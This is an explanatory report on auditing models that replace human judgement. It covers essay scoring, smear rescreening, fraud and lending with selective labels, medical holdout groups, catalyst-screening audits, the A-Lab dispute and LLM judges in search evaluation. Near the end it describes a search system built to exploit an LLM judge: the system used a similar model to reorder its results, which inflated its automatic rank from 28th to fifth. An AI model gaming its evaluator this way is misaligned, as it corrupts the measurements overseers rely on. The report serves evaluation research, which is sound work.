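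About 70% of the third-grade tests submitted across the state got higher scores when rescored, as did 85% of the roughly 450 from Dallas. Schools may have chosen third-grade tests more carefully, or the engine may mark younger children too harshly. The agency could find out by having people rescore 2,000 randomly chosen third-grade essays without seeing the engine's marks. That would measure the share a human would score higher to within about 2 percentage points. Doing the same with essays first marked by people would show how much of that share is ordinary disagreement between scorers.

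Recent changes have added more human scoring, but none of it is a random audit. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency (2026) has automatically rescored essays in reading and language arts when a student is within one point of the next performance level. A state law will require this from the 2027–28 school year, according to another agency notice, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. This is a sensible use of human scorers, since one point matters most to these students, but results from borderline students can't be generalized to everyone else.

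In September 2026 the agency announced that a review had raised the scores on about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams. The review covered answers of a word, number or short phrase, none of which the engine had graded (Texas Public Radio, *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve*, 2026), so the result is not a finding about the engine.

### Second readings of cervical smears

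US laboratories examine cervical smears, which are slides of cells, for early signs of cancer. Federal rules require a second, qualified person to review at least 10% of the cases that a laboratory's screeners read as negative, unless the laboratory has only one such person. This audit checks human readers, but its design would suit a model just as well because it reviews cases that the first reader did not flag.

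The sample combines randomly selected cases with cases deliberately chosen from patients at higher risk. New York State's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed a similar 10% standard for its own laboratories, with cases drawn at random from the total caseload and including patients at increased risk of cervical cancer. Checking more of the high-risk patients finds more missed disease, but the laboratory then has to weight the results. Suppose it has 9,000 ordinary negative cases, of which 0.5% are really abnormal, and 1,000 high-risk negative cases, of which 3% are. The true miss rate is 75 in 10,000, or 0.75%. If the laboratory reviews 500 cases from each group, it will find about 17 or 18 abnormal ones, an apparent miss rate of 1.75%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the 10,000 cases corrects the estimate.

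Each laboratory must count how many of these reviews change a negative result to an abnormal one, and compare each screener with the laboratory as a whole. Larger laboratories can estimate their miss rate more precisely, because precision depends on the number of cases reviewed and hardly at all on the percentage. A small laboratory with 2,000 negative cases a year reviews 200 of them, and even if it finds no errors, its true miss rate could be as high as 1.5%. A laboratory with 500,000 negative cases reviews 50,000, far more than it needs to estimate its overall miss rate, though it may need that many to compare its screeners.

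A random 10% review also leaves about 90% of the missed cases unfound. The rules partly make up for this with a targeted check. When a patient turns out to have a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years.

The second reader can miss the same abnormal cells as the first, and she knows that a colleague has already called the slide negative. The Illinois court avoided the second problem by mixing accepted and rejected documents in one batch. A laboratory could similarly mix in slides already confirmed as abnormal, which would also show how often the second reader misses them.

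## Measuring outcomes that the model's own decisions hide

A laboratory can re-read a cervical smear because the slide still exists, but a lender can't check whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, because no loan was made. Similarly, blocking a payment hides whether it was honest, and treating a patient hides how the illness would have gone without treatment. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which the true outcome is seen for only some cases and the decision determines which ones. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its example. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime, but a defendant in jail has little chance to do either.

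An ordinary audit sample can't measure outcomes that the model's decisions prevented. The water utility can culture any unflagged bottle, because any contamination is still in the water. But a lender that draws 500 refused applications at random has no repayment records to check, because it never made those loans.

Suppose a lender approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants and 300 of them default. If it had lent to everyone, the default rate could have been from 3% to 43%, depending on how many of the other 4,000 would have defaulted. Narrowing that range requires an assumption, usually that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same recorded characteristics. The assumption fails if staff overrule the score for reasons that aren't in the data, such as a court judgment for debt.

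In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could check methods that rely on such assumptions because their micro-lending data included a sample of loans approved at random. They found that tests on accepted borrowers alone gave misleading results. Guessing how refused applicants would have behaved, which lenders call reject inference, could improve the scoring model only modestly. Correcting the evaluation was more useful, and their results suggest it could raise profit by about 8% when a lender uses it to decide how many applicants to accept.

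### Letting a few blocked payments through

The most direct remedy is to overrule the model at random in a small share of cases and see what happens. Suppose a payment company's model marks 10,000 payments for blocking. The company lets a random 5% through, and 300 of those 500 prove fraudulent. So about 60% of the model's blocks are right, give or take 4 percentage points. At $80 per fraudulent payment, the test costs $24,000, less whatever the company earns on the 200 honest payments. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many releases and cost $96,000, again less the earnings on honest payments.

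Each released payment had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so it stands for 20 payments. The company can estimate that the 10,000 included 6,000 frauds and 4,000 honest payments. The general method is inverse-probability weighting. If yᵢ is 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the payment's chance of going through, the estimated number of frauds is

sum of yᵢ / pᵢ over all payments that went through.

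The estimate is right on average as long as every payment had a known chance above zero.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, Manapat describes how the payments company Stripe uses this method. In his example, a company trains and deploys a fraud model, then trains another the same way a year later, and the second is much worse. He says the main cause is that the first model has been blocking fraud, which removes those cases from the data used to train and test the second, though people often assume that the fraudsters have adapted.

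A company can recover the missing outcomes by letting through a random sample of the payments its model would block. Manapat imagines a million payments, of which 900,000 have low scores and go through, 10,000 of them fraudulent. The company also releases 5,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring payments, and 4,000 prove fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20, so the high-scoring group contains about 80,000 frauds, and the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. The company gives released payments the same weight of 20 when it trains the next model. It can also test any number of new models on the same records, provided it logs each payment's score, its chance of release, and both the model's decision and the final one.

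Manapat recommends releasing more of the borderline payments and very few of those with the highest scores, which are almost certainly fraud. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 payments in the first example are borderline, and that 30% of these and 80% of the other 6,000 are fraudulent.

| Payments released | Frauds let through | Cost | Share of all blocks that are right | Share of borderline blocks that are right |
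|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of both groups | 300 | $24,000 | 60% ± 4 points | 30% ± 6 points |
| 10% of borderline, 1% of the rest | 168 | $13,440 | 60% ± 6 points | 30% ± 4 points |

The second rule is cheaper and better for deciding whether to raise the threshold, but it gives a less precise estimate of the model's overall performance. Very low release rates make that estimate even less precise. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of release has a weight of 10,000, and Stripe's first charts of its model's accuracy jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window. Repeated attempts with the same card aren't independent cases, so Manapat suggests releasing or blocking all the attempts in a payment session together.

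Insurers face a similar problem, since they usually learn whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that an insurer that investigates only suspicious claims can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud. It proposes choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. Under Stripe's rule, the probability of selection falls as the predicted chance of fraud rises. The rules differ because investigating a suspicious claim may save the insurer money, while releasing a suspicious payment will probably lose money.

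Results also arrive late. Cardholders can take two months to dispute a payment, and by then the pattern of fraud may have changed. Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that without a limit on how fast the risk can change, the same records are consistent with a current error rate of zero and one of 100%. His method therefore requires a company to state a limit in advance. If a company accepts 1% fraud among automatically approved payments, has audit results that are 60 days old on average, and assumes the fraud rate can rise by at most 0.005 percentage points a day, it must allow 0.3 points for the age of the results. The audits must then show a rate of no more than 0.7%, including sampling error.

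Deng tested the method with simulated audits on three sets of financial-crime data. Assuming no change over time, the method allowed software to decide 67% to 84% of cases. Auditing too few cases delayed automation, and auditing too many used up the analyst time that automation was supposed to save.

### Holding out a group from the score

In medicine, a prediction often leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose women with certain test results have an 8% risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that raises blood pressure. Their doctors see a high risk score and prescribe aspirin, which we'll assume halves the risk. If someone then updates the score using these women's records, the new score will put their risk at 4%, and doctors who trust it may stop prescribing aspirin.

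*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a held-out group to prevent this. For a random selection of patients, nobody calculates the score, and doctors follow the best practice available without it. Researchers then fit the next version of the model to data from those patients. Patients who had a score but went untreated can't replace this group, because their doctors may have had good reasons not to treat them.

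A larger held-out group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more people without one. With N people in total and n held out, the expected cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost per person without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost with a score fitted to n people. Here the cost is the number of cases of pre-eclampsia. As an invented example, take 400,000 pregnancies, with 24 cases per 1,000 women without a score and 20 per 1,000 with a perfect one. A score fitted to n women adds 1/n to each woman's risk.

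| Women held out | Extra cases among them | Extra cases from errors in the new score | Total extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 399 | 403 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 79 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 39 | 79 |
| 20,000 | 80 | 19 | 99 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 3 | 403 |

The best hold-out size is about 10,000. Holding out 5,000 too few leads to 20 more cases, compared with about 7 for holding out 5,000 too many. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also recommend erring on the large side. For a real pre-eclampsia score and about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, two of their methods gave best sizes of 10,271 and 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases. These figures are illustrative because they had to use published summaries and synthetic data. Under common assumptions, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so four times as many pregnancies would require holding out only twice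 as many women.

Comparing the held-out group with the other women also shows whether the score is helping. In the invented example, about 240 of the 10,000 held-out women would develop pre-eclampsia. If the score were nearly perfect, the rate among the others would be 200 in every 10,000, which is 0.4 percentage points lower, give or take 0.3.

The obvious objection is that 40 of those women become ill who might otherwise have stayed well. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a held-out group the score becomes less accurate for everyone. This is a good argument if the risks are changing, but they acknowledge that a score whose accuracy is stable may not need updating. They also accept that the method can't be used where it would be unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score. The method is easier to defend for a condition like tooth decay, where the harm is small and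 dentists manage well without a score.

Doctors who use the score every day may learn to guess it for held-out patients. Assigning different doctors to the two groups would prevent this, but the groups could then differ because of the doctors.

### When accuracy rises because patients are worse off

Organisations without a holdout group often just keep checking whether the predictions come true, and a harmful model can pass that check. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients with the best prospects, those with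 slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

An invented example shows what happens to the model's accuracy. Of 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours, 600 survive six months whether or not they receive radiotherapy. Of 1,000 with fast-growing tumours, 400 survive six months if they receive it and 200 if they don't.

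| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing | 600 | 600 |
| Survivors, fast-growing | 400 | 200 |
| Share of survivors the model predicted would survive | 60% | 75% |
| Share of deaths the model predicted | 60% | 67% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

For a model that only sorts patients into two groups, the AUROC is the average of the two percentages. The model looks better under the new policy, although the policy causes 200 more deaths within six months.

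Conversely, if doctors start treating people who the model predicts are at high risk of a heart attack, and the treatment works, fewer of them have heart attacks, so the predictions look worse. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it even though it was helping to prevent heart attacks.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in each simple case:

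| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| People at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| People with a good chance of a good outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| People with a good chance of a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that nothing else has changed. In a real hospital, a new scanner or a different mix of patients could also lower the AUROC, so the table is better as a warning than as a test.

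Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in the same simple setting, that a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients whose outcomes didn't depend on it. They think the best test is a trial that randomises clinicians' access to the model, as Penda Health's did, and compares their patients' outcomes.

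A self-fulfilling prediction can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model used to decide who can have ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the model gives some stem-cell transplant patients less than a 10% chance of survival, doctors don't offer them ECMO. ECMO may improve until it could save many of these patients, but the hospital's data won't show the improvement because none of them receive the treatment.

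### Comparing ways to monitor such models

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of monitoring designs for this situation. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians can respond to a prediction by booking a follow-up appointment. If they do this for most high-risk patients and the appointments prevent readmissions, a naive monitor will count fewer readmissions than the model predicted.

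Feng and colleagues considered three things a hospital could monitor: the share of predictions that are correct overall, that share within chosen groups of patients, and whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group. The hospital could monitor each using ordinary records or data from patients it assigns to follow-up at random. Using ordinary records for any of the three requires assuming that they include everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome, which nobody can verify from the records alone. Using them for either of the first two also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of getting each treatment. This requirement is more likely to fail when the model is more accurate, because clinicians may follow its advice almost every time.

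In simulations, the researchers made the true risks change suddenly after 500 patients and measured how soon each design raised an alarm. The naive monitor was the fastest in some scenarios and among the slowest in others. Of the designs that accounted for the effect of treatment, checking for overly extreme risks was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Randomising follow-up sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments, who were the minority in ordinary practice, but slowed it when the change affected patients without them. Feng and colleagues judged that checking for extreme risks in ordinary records was a reasonable choice for this model, though that conclusion depends on how well those records explain clinicians' decisions.

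The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes CheckerBoard, a method intended to distinguish drift caused by the model's own influence from drift with other causes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses interventions on a set number of cases to test whether predictions are changing outcomes at all, and explains how to repeat the test over time. Repeating a randomised trial for every software update is expensive, so *Just Trial Once* (2025) proposes using one trial to assess later versions of a model. This approach assumes that a model affects patients only through its output and its overall performance.

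### When random release is unacceptable

Few people would let a court release dangerous defendants at random to test a risk score. Other ways to learn about hidden outcomes each require an assumption that random release does not.

Disagreement between decision-makers is one source of evidence, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops it into a formal method. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 60 reoffend, and the lenient judge releases 800, of whom 112 reoffend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus 200 more, then 52 of those extra 200 reoffend, or 26%. The calculation fails if the two judges favour different kinds of defendant. It also gives no information about the 200 whom both would detain.

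This evidence disappears if one model with one threshold replaces all the judges. A court could preserve some of it by randomly applying one of two thresholds it considers safe. This still releases some defendants at random, but only those about whom reasonable judges might disagree.

Without random assignment, analysts can compare released and detained defendants who have similar records, but judges often see things that the records omit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then give only a range for a policy's performance. Exact estimates require the recorded facts to account for the decisions, and every kind of defendant to have some chance of release.

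Delaying an action can also reveal the truth. A payment company could let a suspicious sale go through but hold back the seller's money for two months, so that the cardholder has time to object. This assumes that the truth emerges during the delay and that the delay doesn't change it. Two months is a long wait for an honest shop, and some cardholders never notice a fraudulent charge.

A second reader's judgement can sometimes stand in for the missing outcome. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using experts' judgements as labels where the experts are consistent. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but they may also share a mistake or a prejudice. A follow-up paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), considers hotlines for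 reports of child maltreatment, where the outcome is visible only if a screener decides that a call needs investigating. The method did best in every case the paper simulated except the one identified as the method's failure mode.

A hotline could check whether its screeners are right when they agree by investigating a small random share of the calls they would all dismiss. Unlike releasing a defendant, investigating a call adds a precaution instead of removing one. But an investigation distresses a family that has done nothing wrong, just as a random tax audit burdens an honest taxpayer.

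## Auditing a model that picks the best of many candidates

Unlike a lender that has refused a loan, a laboratory can go back and test a material that its model rejected, but testing every candidate would take too long. Chemists, materials scientists and machine-learning engineers therefore use models to score thousands of candidates, such as catalysts, crystals or neural-network designs, and often use only the one with the highest score. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) explain how to check a model used this way and show that an ordinary random audit can give badly misleading results.

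### Why the top candidate disappoints

Suppose a laboratory uses a model to score 1,000 catalysts that all have a true yield of 70%. The model's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The catalyst with the highest score is the one whose yield the model overestimates most, and its predicted yield will typically be about 80%. Its actual yield will then be about 10 percentage points lower than predicted, even though the model is unbiased.

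Ma and Zhao give bounds on this selection error. If the model's errors average zero and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected over-prediction for the top candidate out of N is at most

2σ√(ln N).

When all the candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, as in the catalyst example, it is at least

(1 − 1/e) σ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N),

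where Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N. For 1,000 candidates, the bounds are about 5.3σ and 2.0σ. A tighter upper bound in the paper's proofs, σ√(2 ln(N + 1)), gives 3.7σ. The error can be much smaller if the candidates' true values differ by far more than the model's errors, because the true values then largely determine the ranking.

Average accuracy gives little warning of this. The usual measure is R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the model scores them all correctly except for one worthless candidate, which it scores at 1.1. Its R-squared is 0.995, but it picks the worthless candidate. A model can also have a very low R-squared and pick correctly. If there are only two candidates,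 worth 0 and 1, a model that triples every value has an R-squared of −7 but picks the right one.

The quality of a model's choice depends on how it ranks the candidates. Ma and Zhao prove that the model's pick from any set of candidates is within a given tolerance of the best one if and only if, for any two candidates that differ in quality by more than that tolerance, the model scores the better one higher.

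### What a random audit misses

Suppose the laboratory tests randomly chosen catalysts and finds that the model badly over-predicts 0.1% of them. If each search covers 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one of them is badly over-predicted is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. In the worst case, these candidates always get the highest scores, so the model picks a badly over-predicted catalyst in 63% of searches. In the best case, their scores are still too low for the model to pick any of them.

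Auditing a random sample of candidates doesn't show how often a model over-predicts the candidate it picks. Ma and Zhao built two models for the same task using the same method, and the models over-predicted 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. In searches of 1,000 candidates, one model never over-predicted its choice beyond the tolerance, and the other always did.

The laboratory could try to rule out the worst case with a random audit. To keep bad choices below 1% of searches, it would have to show that the model badly over-predicts no more than about 0.001% of candidates. By the rule of three, that takes about 300,000 measurements with no bad results.

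### Auditing the choices

Ma and Zhao's selection-aware audit imitates the search itself:

1. Draw a pool of 1,000 candidates in the same way as for a real search.
2. Let the model score them all and choose one.
3. Measure only that candidate, and record a failure if it falls short of its prediction by more than a tolerance set in advance.
4. Repeat with a new pool.

After about 300 rounds without a failure, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the model's choices are bad. This needs a thousandth as many measurements as the random audit, because each one tests the kind of candidate the laboratory would use.

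A model can pass this audit and still miss the best candidate. For example, it may correctly predict a 70% yield for the catalyst it chooses but under-predict another that yields 90%. To check for this, the laboratory measures two candidates in each round, the model's choice and a new one drawn at random, and counts how often the new one is better by more than the tolerance. The chance that a search misses a clearly better candidate is at most that rate multiplied by N, the number of candidates in the pool. For pools of 100, showing that this happens in no more than 10% of searches requires showing that the rate is below 0.1%, which takes 2,995 rounds, or 5,990 measurements. Ma and Zhao prove that no other audit design can greatly reduce the number of measurements in general.

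Guaranteeing a minimum quality takes far fewer measurements. The laboratory runs 120 rounds, measures the model's choice in each, and takes the 12th-lowest result as its floor. It can then be 95% confident that no more than 20% of future choices will fall below the floor. A floor is enough for a laboratory that needs a good catalyst and doesn't mind missing the best one. In Ma and Zhao's tests, a standard method calculated a floor from 120 random candidates, and up to 99% of the model's choices fell below it. At most 15% fell below the audited floor.

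### How a model can confirm itself

Under Ma and Zhao's separation rule, predictions can be used to choose what to test next and to help train other models, but conclusions about which candidate is best, when to stop searching and what value to report must be based only on measurements. They prove that, with valid confidence intervals, these conclusions hold at the stated confidence even if someone designed the model to mislead, though a bad model can still waste experiments.

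Without the rule, a model can confirm its own mistake with certainty. Suppose catalyst A yields 40% and catalyst B yields 60%, but the model predicts 60% for A and 40% for B. Software keeps an average for each catalyst, with a margin of 40/√k points either side after k results, and declares a winner once the two ranges no longer overlap. Each round, the software adds the model's prediction for each catalyst to that catalyst's average as if it were a new measurement.

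The averages stay at 60% for A and 40% for B while the margins shrink. After 17 rounds, the range is 50.3% to 69.7% for A and 30.3% to 49.7% for B, so the software picks A. It will pick A every time, even though nobody has run an experiment, because it wrongly counts the same prediction as 17 independent pieces of evidence.

The separation rule allows some uses of predictions in an estimate. The difference estimator, which the water utility used to correct its yearly average, includes predictions but corrects them with measurements from a random sample. Ma and Zhao's proof applies to predictions that someone treats as measurements.

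### Tests on problems with known answers

Ma and Zhao tested the audit on three machine-learning problems for which every option's result was already known. The options were 1,152 settings for one learning method, 576 settings for another, and 15,625 neural-network designs from a public benchmark. Here a "measurement" is the result of training a system.

Ma and Zhao fitted 432 models to predict these results, using six types of model, three amounts of training data and four random starting points for each problem. They trained half the models on representative data and the rest only on the worse half of the options. For searches of 100 candidates, they then calculated how far each model's choice fell short of the best candidate. The table shows how well two measures ranked the models by this shortfall, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The audit is the version with two measurements per round.

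| Problem and training data | Audit, many rounds | Audit, 120 rounds | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 settings, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,152 settings, worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 576 settings, representative | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 576 settings, worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Neural networks, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Neural networks, worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

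The 120-round column is the fairer test, because an audit with thousands of rounds is close to measuring search performance directly. R-squared was a reasonable guide on the two smaller problems but a poor one for neural networks, and a user could not have known this from the R-squared figure alone.

Finding a neural network in the top 1% takes about 100 measurements if someone picks designs at random, and about 4 if an audited model first screens pools of 100. This 25-fold saving leaves out the 200 measurements used to train the model and the 120 used to audit it. Including them, the saving is 14-fold for a project that needs 100 good designs, and the model reduces the total number of measurements once a project needs about four. Picking at random is a weak baseline, though, and a smarter search without a model would narrow the gap.

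In a separate test on the 1,152 settings, a model-guided search needed 94 measurements to reach a target quality, while a random search needed 204. A model trained on the worse settings predicted a score of 0.43 for a setting that actually scored 0.34, and nobody verified the model's choice.

### What the guarantee assumes

An audit covers one fixed model and future pools of the same size, drawn independently and in the same way as the audited ones. It covers single choices, not chains of decisions in which one error affects the next. If the measurements are noisy, the guaranteed floor needs an extra margin.

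The guarantee no longer holds after retraining, because retraining can change which candidates the model over-predicts. The two models with nearly equal error rates on random candidates came from the same method, but only one was safe to use. The laboratory therefore has to audit the retrained model with new measurements.

The audit's guarantee also no longer holds if the candidates change. In theory, the guarantee for pools of 100 can fail completely if as few as 3% of candidates start coming from a different source. The decline was slower in Ma and Zhao's tests. When they mixed in weaker neural networks, the share of choices below the floor first exceeded the 20% limit at a shift of about 20%. Laboratories rarely know how large a shift is, so repeating the audit is safer than relying on that figure. Another 120 measurements restored a valid floor in all 48 cases.

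The two-measurement audit is also conservative. It counts a failure whenever the new candidate beats the model's choice, even if the model would have chosen that candidate had it been in the pool, so even a perfect model fails some rounds. On one simulated problem with several nearly equal best options, the audit's upper limit on a perfect model's failure rate was about 73%, although the true rate was zero. Failing this audit means only that the laboratory has not shown the model to be safe.

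### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used software both to choose what to make and to check what it had made. Its robots mix and heat powders to make crystals that databases list as predicted to be stable. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

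The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays depends on how the atoms are arranged. Machine-learning models interpreted the measured patterns. The lab had no experimental patterns for its target compounds, so the software used patterns simulated from the predicted structures. Those structures were all ordered, meaning each element had its own positions in the crystal, but in many real crystals two elements share positions at random. The same simplification therefore affected both the prediction and the check on it.

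Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They looked most closely at 36 compounds that the laboratory counted as full successes, and found one or more of these problems in 35 of them:

| Problem | Compounds |
|---|---|
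| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| Very poor match between the proposed structure and the X-ray pattern | 18 |
| Analysis used a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Correctly identified, but already known | 3 |

Five of the compounds were probably related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians knew. The critics had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they do not present their interpretations as definitive.

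In December 2023, Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to early criticism. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided more data supporting the results and agreed that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues went further in their *Author Correction*, which *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) dates to January 2026. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding 4 inconclusive. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

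The correction withdraws the claim that the compounds were new to science, but it does not establish how many had the ordered structure that the databases predicted. The re-analysis used the same X-ray patterns, and X-rays can barely distinguish some pairs of elements, such as tin and antimony. Settling those cases would take a different kind of measurement.

A small independent check before publication would probably have exposed the problem. If the critics are right that 24 of the 36 compounds show no evidence of order, an expert who examined 3 of the 36 at random would have had a 97% chance of picking at least one of those 24. Dairaghi reports that the A-Lab group has since developed a system that sends ambiguous X-ray results to a human expert. This should help, but the expert also needs to see a random sample of the results that the software classifies as clear.

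More recently, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tested the databases' predictions directly by trying to make 34 compounds listed as stable or nearly so. Six formed a structure predicted to be stable, and the researchers count three of those as new compounds. Ten formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, the same problem the critics had found at the A-Lab. The researchers used only one method, melting the ingredients together in an electric arc, so some of the other compounds might form under different conditions. Success also varies greatly with the kind of compound. The paper cites one study in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-understood chemical family formed, and another in which none of 15 did.

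## AI graders in place of human raters and user experiments

AI developers also have to choose among many new prompts, settings and model versions. They used to pay people to rate the outputs, or run an A/B test, giving the new version to a random selection of users and comparing the results. Both methods are slow, and developers increasingly rely on automated tests that check whether code works, or on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another AI system's output. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how developers came to use judges' verdicts to compare models, filter synthetic training data and supply the rewards in reinforcement learning. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines use the verdicts as ground truth or apply only rough corrections.

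An AI grader that replaces human raters well can still be a poor replacement for an A/B test, so developers need separate evidence for each use.

### Relevance labels for search engines

To evaluate a search engine, someone has to label which results are relevant to each query. Microsoft's Bing has used language models alongside human experts for most of this work since late 2022. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), by the team responsible, reports that GPT-4's labels were 28% more accurate than a typical crowd worker's, at a twentieth of the cost. Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate than the crowd workers.

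Bing could make this comparison because it had a better reference than paid raters. People had marked results as good, neutral or bad during their own searches, which gave about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one. As an audit, trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent work every week, and a team investigates any change in how often they disagree with the model. Large changes were rare, and the investigations favoured the model as often as they favoured the assessors.

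Public evidence comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where NIST's assessors label results from many research groups' search systems. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) compared how the assessors and an LLM judge called Umbrela ranked 75 systems. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The share of system pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders is (1 − τ)/2.

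τ was 0.89 across all the systems, but weak systems are easy to tell apart from strong ones. Among the top 20, τ was 0.51, so the judge reversed the order of about a quarter of the pairs. Some of those reversals may be due to chance, since the assessors labelled only 27 queries.

Clarke and Dietz also describe a system built to exploit the judge, which used GPT-4o to grade and reorder its own results. It came fifth in the automatic ranking and 28th in the human one. They then simulated having every system reorder its results with Umbrela before Umbrela graded them. This improved the results by human standards too, but it made Umbrela unreliable as a measure. Among the top five systems, τ fell to −0.40, meaning that Umbrela ordered 7 of the 10 pairs the opposite way from the human ranking. Developers can therefore undermine a judge's independence without meaning to cheat, by using a similar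 model to improve their product.

The next year's results were better. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) used a group of AI judges that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. On a measure of each system's first 30 results, the judges and the human assessors agreed on which systems came first and second. Among the assessors' top 20 systems, the judges reversed the order of 18 of the 190 pairs, or about 9%, although this comparison used only 22 queries.

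The judges ranked systems more accurately than they scored them. In another part of the exercise, systems wrote answers to questions, and the score was the share of essential facts that an answer fully covered. All 20 systems that the assessors scored by hand got higher scores when GPT-4.1 decided which facts the answers covered. The average difference was 9 percentage points, but it ranged from 3 to 16, so each system needs its own correction from a human-checked sample.

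Individual labels were even less reliable. When research groups submitted automated relevance labels on a five-point scale, the best submissions matched the assessors only 30% to 34% of the time. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) recommends using LLM judges as a noisy first screen to decide which systems are worth evaluating with human assessors. The TREC results support this use, provided the developers haven't built the judge into their systems.

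### When the model is better than the raters

The Bing team describes its model's labels as "beyond human" in most cases. If so, there seems little point in checking the model against people who make more mistakes. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) points out that human labels used as the gold standard can't show when a model has surpassed them.

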